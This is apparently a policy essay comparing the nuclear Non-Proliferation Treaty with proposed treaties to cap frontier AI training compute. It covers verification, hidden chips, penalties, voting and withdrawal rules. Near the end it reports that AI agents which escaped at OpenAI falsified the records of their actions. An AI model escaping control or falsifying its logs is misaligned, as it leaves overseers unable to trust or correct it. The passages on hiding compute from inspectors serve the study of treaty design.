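| How visible it is | Radioactive material in special plants, some of them hidden | Large data centres, whose purpose is hard to tell from outside |
| How fast it changes | The amount needed for a bomb has barely changed | Developers need less computing power each year for the same ability |
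| How many hold it | Five states when the treaty opened | A few companies in two countries, with others months behind |
| Civilian value | Electricity, medicine and research | Possible gains in most industries |
| Role of companies | Suppliers and plant operators | Developers and owners of the systems |

The nuclear comparison holds up best for chips. As Hatz reports, Sastry and colleagues point out that chips, like the equipment for enriching uranium, are physical and come from a few suppliers. They add that chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and that a finished model has no nuclear equivalent. Unlike a state that gives away a bomb, a company that publishes a model still has it, but anyone can copy the model and the company can't recall it.

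A more serious difference is how quickly a cap on computing power would become outdated. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability every year, to a third of its previous level. After three years, a training run at the cap would achieve what takes 27 times as much computing power today (3 × 3 × 3). At that rate, a cap that nobody lowers would soon stop limiting much. The IAEA, by contrast, has been able to use about the same figure for a bomb's worth of uranium for decades.

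AI's civilian value gives countries more to lose by joining an agreement. Most NPT members gave up a weapon they were never going to build, and kept their right to nuclear energy. A strict cap on AI would also hold back medicine, science and ordinary business, so even a country with no rival could lose a lot by joining. The companies that would bear much of that loss can lobby the governments negotiating the agreement. Governments built the first nuclear bombs themselves and did not have to persuade a private owner to stop.

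The number of holders looks more favourable to an agreement, because two governments could cover nearly all frontier development. Neither wants criminals or terrorists to have AI that can break into banks and power grids. But Article I of the NPT also bars the nuclear powers from handing their weapons to others, and both leaders in AI are moving towards sharing theirs. Chinese companies publish cheap models for anyone to use, and China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent said in September that the United States needed more open models of its own to compete.

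## Entry, inspection, review and exit rules for an AI agreement

Researchers have written detailed rules for an agreement that would limit frontier AI. They disagree on many of the points that have divided NPT members, including whether the agreement should expire, who may change it and how much notice a departing state must give. As with nuclear inspections, checking what a state declares would be much easier than discovering what it hides.

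### Published designs

The fullest design is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft in fifteen articles by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure training. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that many, so the ban would rule out some runs of a size that companies have already completed. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24.

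Finke deals mainly with how a cap on training should end. The table compares the two designs, with chips measured in units of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Rule | MIRI draft | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | NATO members and China |
| Rewards | Members may own and buy AI chips under supervision | The other signatories' restraint |
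| Outsiders | No AI chips or chipmaking equipment; sabotage or attack if they try to build superintelligence | Pressure to sign |
| Inspection | Constant monitoring of every group of chips larger than 16 H100s; up to 20 short-notice inspections per country each year | Left to other proposals |
| Review | A conference every three years | A new body has five years to propose conditions for raising the cap |
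| Voting | The United States and China must agree | The parties must agree on the conditions |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months, during which the state gives up its large groups of chips | Four months |
| Penalties | Loss of hardware, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Mainly damage to reputation |

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) offers a strategy rather than a treaty, so it has no rules for joining, voting or leaving. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rival powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any state that bids for AI dominance, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres. The strategy also aims to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from rogue actors. In effect, it keeps the last row of the MIRI column and drops most of the other rows.

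Drafts have come to give the great powers more control. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the NPT and the chemical weapons treaty. In *Article III* from If Anyone Builds It, an earlier version of the MIRI text, a conference of all members would have elected the governing council. The later draft gives the council to the United States and China, which may admit others. Other members can suggest amendments, but the council need not adopt them.

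The training cap would apply equally to everyone. But most governments would have less say over the rules than under the NPT, which many of them call discriminatory, because an NPT amendment needs a majority of members. The draft justifies this on the grounds that two governments can change a rule faster than 190 can, and that neither power would join unless the agreement suited its interests.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but many governments do not recognise it as a state, which makes its entry into an agreement awkward. It is not a party to the NPT, yet it accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. The draft sensibly proposes something similar for chips.

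The draft's main reward is permission to keep AI chips, which a state outside the agreement would lose. In Verdier's terms, this is closer to a penalty for staying out than a reward for joining. If so, his model implies that a heavier penalty would be needed to deter cheating by states brought in this way.

### What inspectors could check now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors four tasks: confirming that developers trained their declared models as they say they did, that the models meet any standards the rules set, that known data centres have done no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A cheat will exploit whichever task inspectors do worst, so the system is roughly as good as its weakest part.

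They describe six sources of evidence. The three technical sources are security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record signs such as power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these human sources with little preparation, though whistleblowing works only if somebody involved in the cheating is willing to talk. A determined state could probably get round the technical sources until engineers improve them substantially.

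Work published in 2026 has done little to change this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as usable now, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's data traffic. The records would give inspectors raw evidence of what the chips did, but inspectors would still have to work out whether it broke a rule.

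Governments could first practise inspections on exported chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that an auditor could direct a live video tour of a foreign data centre, or ask a buyer at short notice to send back particular chips. These checks would detect violations but not stop them.

New chips are fairly easy to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the special memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Existing chips are harder to track. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred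 data centres of 10,000 chips each.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building that size. One program for reading satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. A state that hid its chips would be harder to catch, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

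How much a hidden site matters depends on where the cap is set. By the MIRI draft's estimate, 16 H100s would need two years to reach its cap of 10^24 operations. The table below scales up that estimate, on the generous assumption that larger groups of chips work just as efficiently. The last column uses 10^27, the loosest cap among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

| Hidden chips (H100s) | How easy the site is to find | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 |
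|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling looks like a hotel's or a hospital's | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Usually visible from satellites unless concealed | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 4 months |

A strict cap on training compute would block more of the dangerous models, but a violator could exceed it with hardware that fits in a shipping container. Inspectors could enforce a loose cap fairly well today, but it would become inadequate as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third every year, a run of 10^24 operations will achieve in a little over six years what takes 10^27 now.

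The MIRI draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient. By the draft's estimate, the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so inspectors could interview many of them and watch where they go to work. A few researchers with ordinary computers would be harder to notice, according to the draft. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that published work on checking such limits could help people evade them.

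Baker and colleagues leave small-scale uses out of their plan. For example, a government could run a trained model on relatively few chips to plan cyberattacks, and this might go undetected under an agreement built around data centres.

### What poor detection does to the penalty

Verdier's model gives some idea of what this costs. Take the most reluctant state from the earlier example, which gains 6 from cheating (z − c), faces a penalty of 1 for staying out (d) and therefore needs a reward of 5 to join. The penalty for cheating must be at least

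s = (z − c)/(1 − q) − a,

where q is the chance that inspectors miss the cheating. When they missed half of all cheats, this came to 7. If they miss 80 per cent, it is 6/0.2 − 5 = 25.

If the other members can't credibly threaten a penalty above 7, they would have to raise the reward from 5 to 23. If the state expects them to punish only half of the cheats they catch, they would have to double the announced penalty to 50. The state has reason to expect this, because the Security Council did not punish North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty or Syria's hidden reactor.

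The speed of AI training makes the problem worse. Suppose inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of finding a secret project in each year it runs. A nuclear programme that takes five years will escape detection about a third of the time, since 0.8^5 ≈ 0.33, and a penalty of 4 is enough to deter it. A training run that takes three months will escape detection about 95 per cent of the time, and the penalty has to exceed 100 to deter it. These numbers are illustrative, but an inspectorate as good as the IAEA would probably deter much less cheating on AI than on bombs.

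The MIRI draft relies on severe penalties. If sanctions fail, members may sabotage or attack facilities that are building superintelligence, and other members promise not to retaliate. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as a way to avoid military conflict, because inspections and a dispute-settlement procedure would come before any use of force.

The strikes on Iran suggest a flaw in this. The draft gathers chips into declared sites partly so that other states can disable them if necessary. A government that saw Natanz bombed after years of inspections might reasonably hide some chips before it signed, which would raise q and therefore the penalty needed. This is an inference from one recent war, and a state confident of its own compliance might still declare all its chips.

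Several of the model's assumptions also fail for AI. Verdier's founders already had nuclear weapons and were paying other states not to build them, whereas the United States and China would have to limit themselves. Each would be the main state able to punish the other, and it is hard to imagine either imposing a penalty of 25 without a war.

The model also assumes that a state can still be punished after it cheats. A state that built superintelligence might be strong enough to ignore any threat, or might lose control of the superintelligence, and then there may be nobody left to punish the state. Members of an agreement would therefore have to detect a violation while the chips were still running.

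The gain from cheating is also much less certain than in the nuclear case. A government that thinks superintelligence would probably kill its own citizens sees no gain in building it secretly and doesn't need to be deterred. The MIRI draft relies heavily on this argument and calls the apparent incentive to cheat "illusory". But a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated would see a very large gain. The size of the penalty needed therefore probably depends more on what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe about the danger than on any clause in the agreement.

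Finally, the model assumes that a state decides whether to cheat. But companies train AI systems, sometimes without telling their governments much, and the systems can act on their own. Trager reports that the AI agents that escaped at OpenAI found a way to falsify the records of their actions. A government could therefore break an agreement without knowing it, though a heavy penalty would still give it a reason to supervise its companies more closely.

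### A time limit or a permanent agreement

Finke recommends that the cap last five years while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to raise it. If the parties can't agree on the organisation's proposals by then, they may extend the cap for two years or end the agreement. The MIRI draft has no time limit and suggests that members lift the restrictions only when conditions are safe, for example after years of success in making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

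Non-nuclear states won the promises of 1995 only because the Non-Proliferation Treaty's first term was ending, which supports putting a time limit on an AI agreement. But a state that prepares for the end of a ban weakens it beforehand. Finke concedes that AI developers would do this, and they could do it faster than a nuclear programme could, by buying chips and building data centres during the last year.

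Finke's proposal also needs agreement to keep the cap in place. NPT members have failed to agree at their last three review conferences, often for reasons that had little to do with the treaty's value. New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The United States and Russia agreed on that extension only days before the treaty was due to expire in February 2021. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired.

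A term that renews automatically unless members vote to stop it looks better than either design, because a deadlocked vote would leave the cap in place, while regular votes would give dissatisfied members some leverage. This is an inference from a clause that Indonesia and others proposed in 1995 and that NPT members never tried. It is also unclear who would vote, since Washington and Beijing would probably not let countries with no AI companies decide when a limit on American and Chinese companies should end.

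### Consensus or majority

Under the MIRI draft, the council can act only if both the United States and China agree. Drafters want this because a majority can adopt a ban without the states that matter most, as 122 governments did in 2017 when they approved a treaty banning nuclear weapons without the support of any nuclear-armed state.

But consensus works badly for accusations of non-compliance. The IAEA's Board decides by majority, so in September 2026 it could report Iran to the Security Council over Russian and Chinese objections. Members of the chemical weapons treaty could likewise suspend Syria by a two-thirds vote despite Russia's opposition, whereas vetoes repeatedly protected Syria in the Security Council.

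The draft requires its council to approve every short-notice inspection unanimously, so as written either superpower could block an inspection of its own sites. The superpowers would still have their intelligence agencies and the inspectors at declared sites, but these sources would be of little use inside a suspected undeclared site.

Letting any member demand an inspection, as the chemical weapons treaty does, would remove the veto, but no government used that right in the treaty's first twenty-five years. Inspections would probably have to be routine, with a fixed number each year, so that requesting one did not amount to a public accusation. This is also an inference, but the IAEA's ordinary inspections have caused far less trouble than its one demand for a special inspection, in North Korea in 1993.

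Consensus works much better for decisions to raise the cap, because a quarrel between the superpowers can't lead to an increase if either can veto it. However, the same veto lets either one block a reduction. The draft lets its director-general tighten the cap at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve. Since better methods make any fixed cap weaker each year, a deadlock would gradually loosen the agreement. A cap that fell automatically every year, unless both governments agreed to hold it, would avoid this. The NPT offers no precedent for such a rule.

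### Notice of withdrawal

The two designs set different notice periods because they guard against different states. Finke wants signatories to be free to respond in time if an outsider has just bought enough chips to catch up. Finke chooses four months because the fastest builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time. Most of the 86 agreements in an earlier survey require longer notice.

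The MIRI draft requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, to hand over its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. After the state has left, the other members may still attack its facilities if it tries to build superintelligence.

The NPT's three-month withdrawal notice period gave the United States time to negotiate with North Korea in 1993 but made little difference in 2003. A longer period would not have helped much if nobody was prepared to use it. A notice period would matter even less in an AI agreement, because a state that kept 10,000 chips could exceed MIRI's proposed cap on training compute about a day after leaving.

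A departing state's obligations during the notice period therefore seem more important than the length of the period. The MIRI draft goes further than France's unadopted proposal for states leaving the NPT, because it covers equipment a state made itself as well as equipment it imported. It is hard to believe that China or the United States would dismantle its AI industry to leave an agreement, and a government that had to do so might prefer to stay and cheat.

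The draft mentions some alternatives that don't depend on the departing state's cooperation. New chips could be made to need regular permission from several governments to keep working, or the two superpowers could install switches that shut down each other's data centres. Neither idea is ready, and each would give a rival control over computers that hospitals and banks might use.

A state can also evade its obligations without withdrawing. Iran stayed in the NPT in 2026 while keeping inspectors away from its main sites. The draft deals with this better than the NPT does, because members must switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify. It could also treat a long refusal to admit inspectors as notice of withdrawal, so that a state could not keep the advantages of membership while hiding its work.

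### Dated duties for the leading states

The MIRI draft gives every member 120 days to list its larger groups of chips and move them into declared sites. It also suggests an easier schedule, with ten days for sites of more than 100,000 chips and another thirty for those above 10,000. These duties would fall most heavily on the United States and China, whereas the NPT's duties with deadlines fall on the states without nuclear weapons.

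The nuclear and chemical record mostly supports setting deadlines. Governments kept their 1995 promise on a test-ban treaty, which had a deadline, better than the promises without one, and Russia and the United States did destroy their chemical weapons, though late. But governments may accept deadlines only for what they already intend to do, or refuse them altogether, as three did in 2015 over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction.

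An AI agreement can't set a date for solving the safety problem, because nobody knows how long that will take, but it could set dates for sharing the benefits of AI. The MIRI draft promises in its preamble to preserve access to those benefits, but it does not say how much the leading states must share, or when. The NPT's history suggests that this is the promise other members would dispute for decades. Baker and colleagues include benefit-sharing among the rules that inspectors could eventually check, for example by testing whether a company gives other countries access to its best model. The agreement could then require the leading states to give the others a stated amount of access each year. The leading states might well refuse, since they could no longer withhold access from a country that displeased them.
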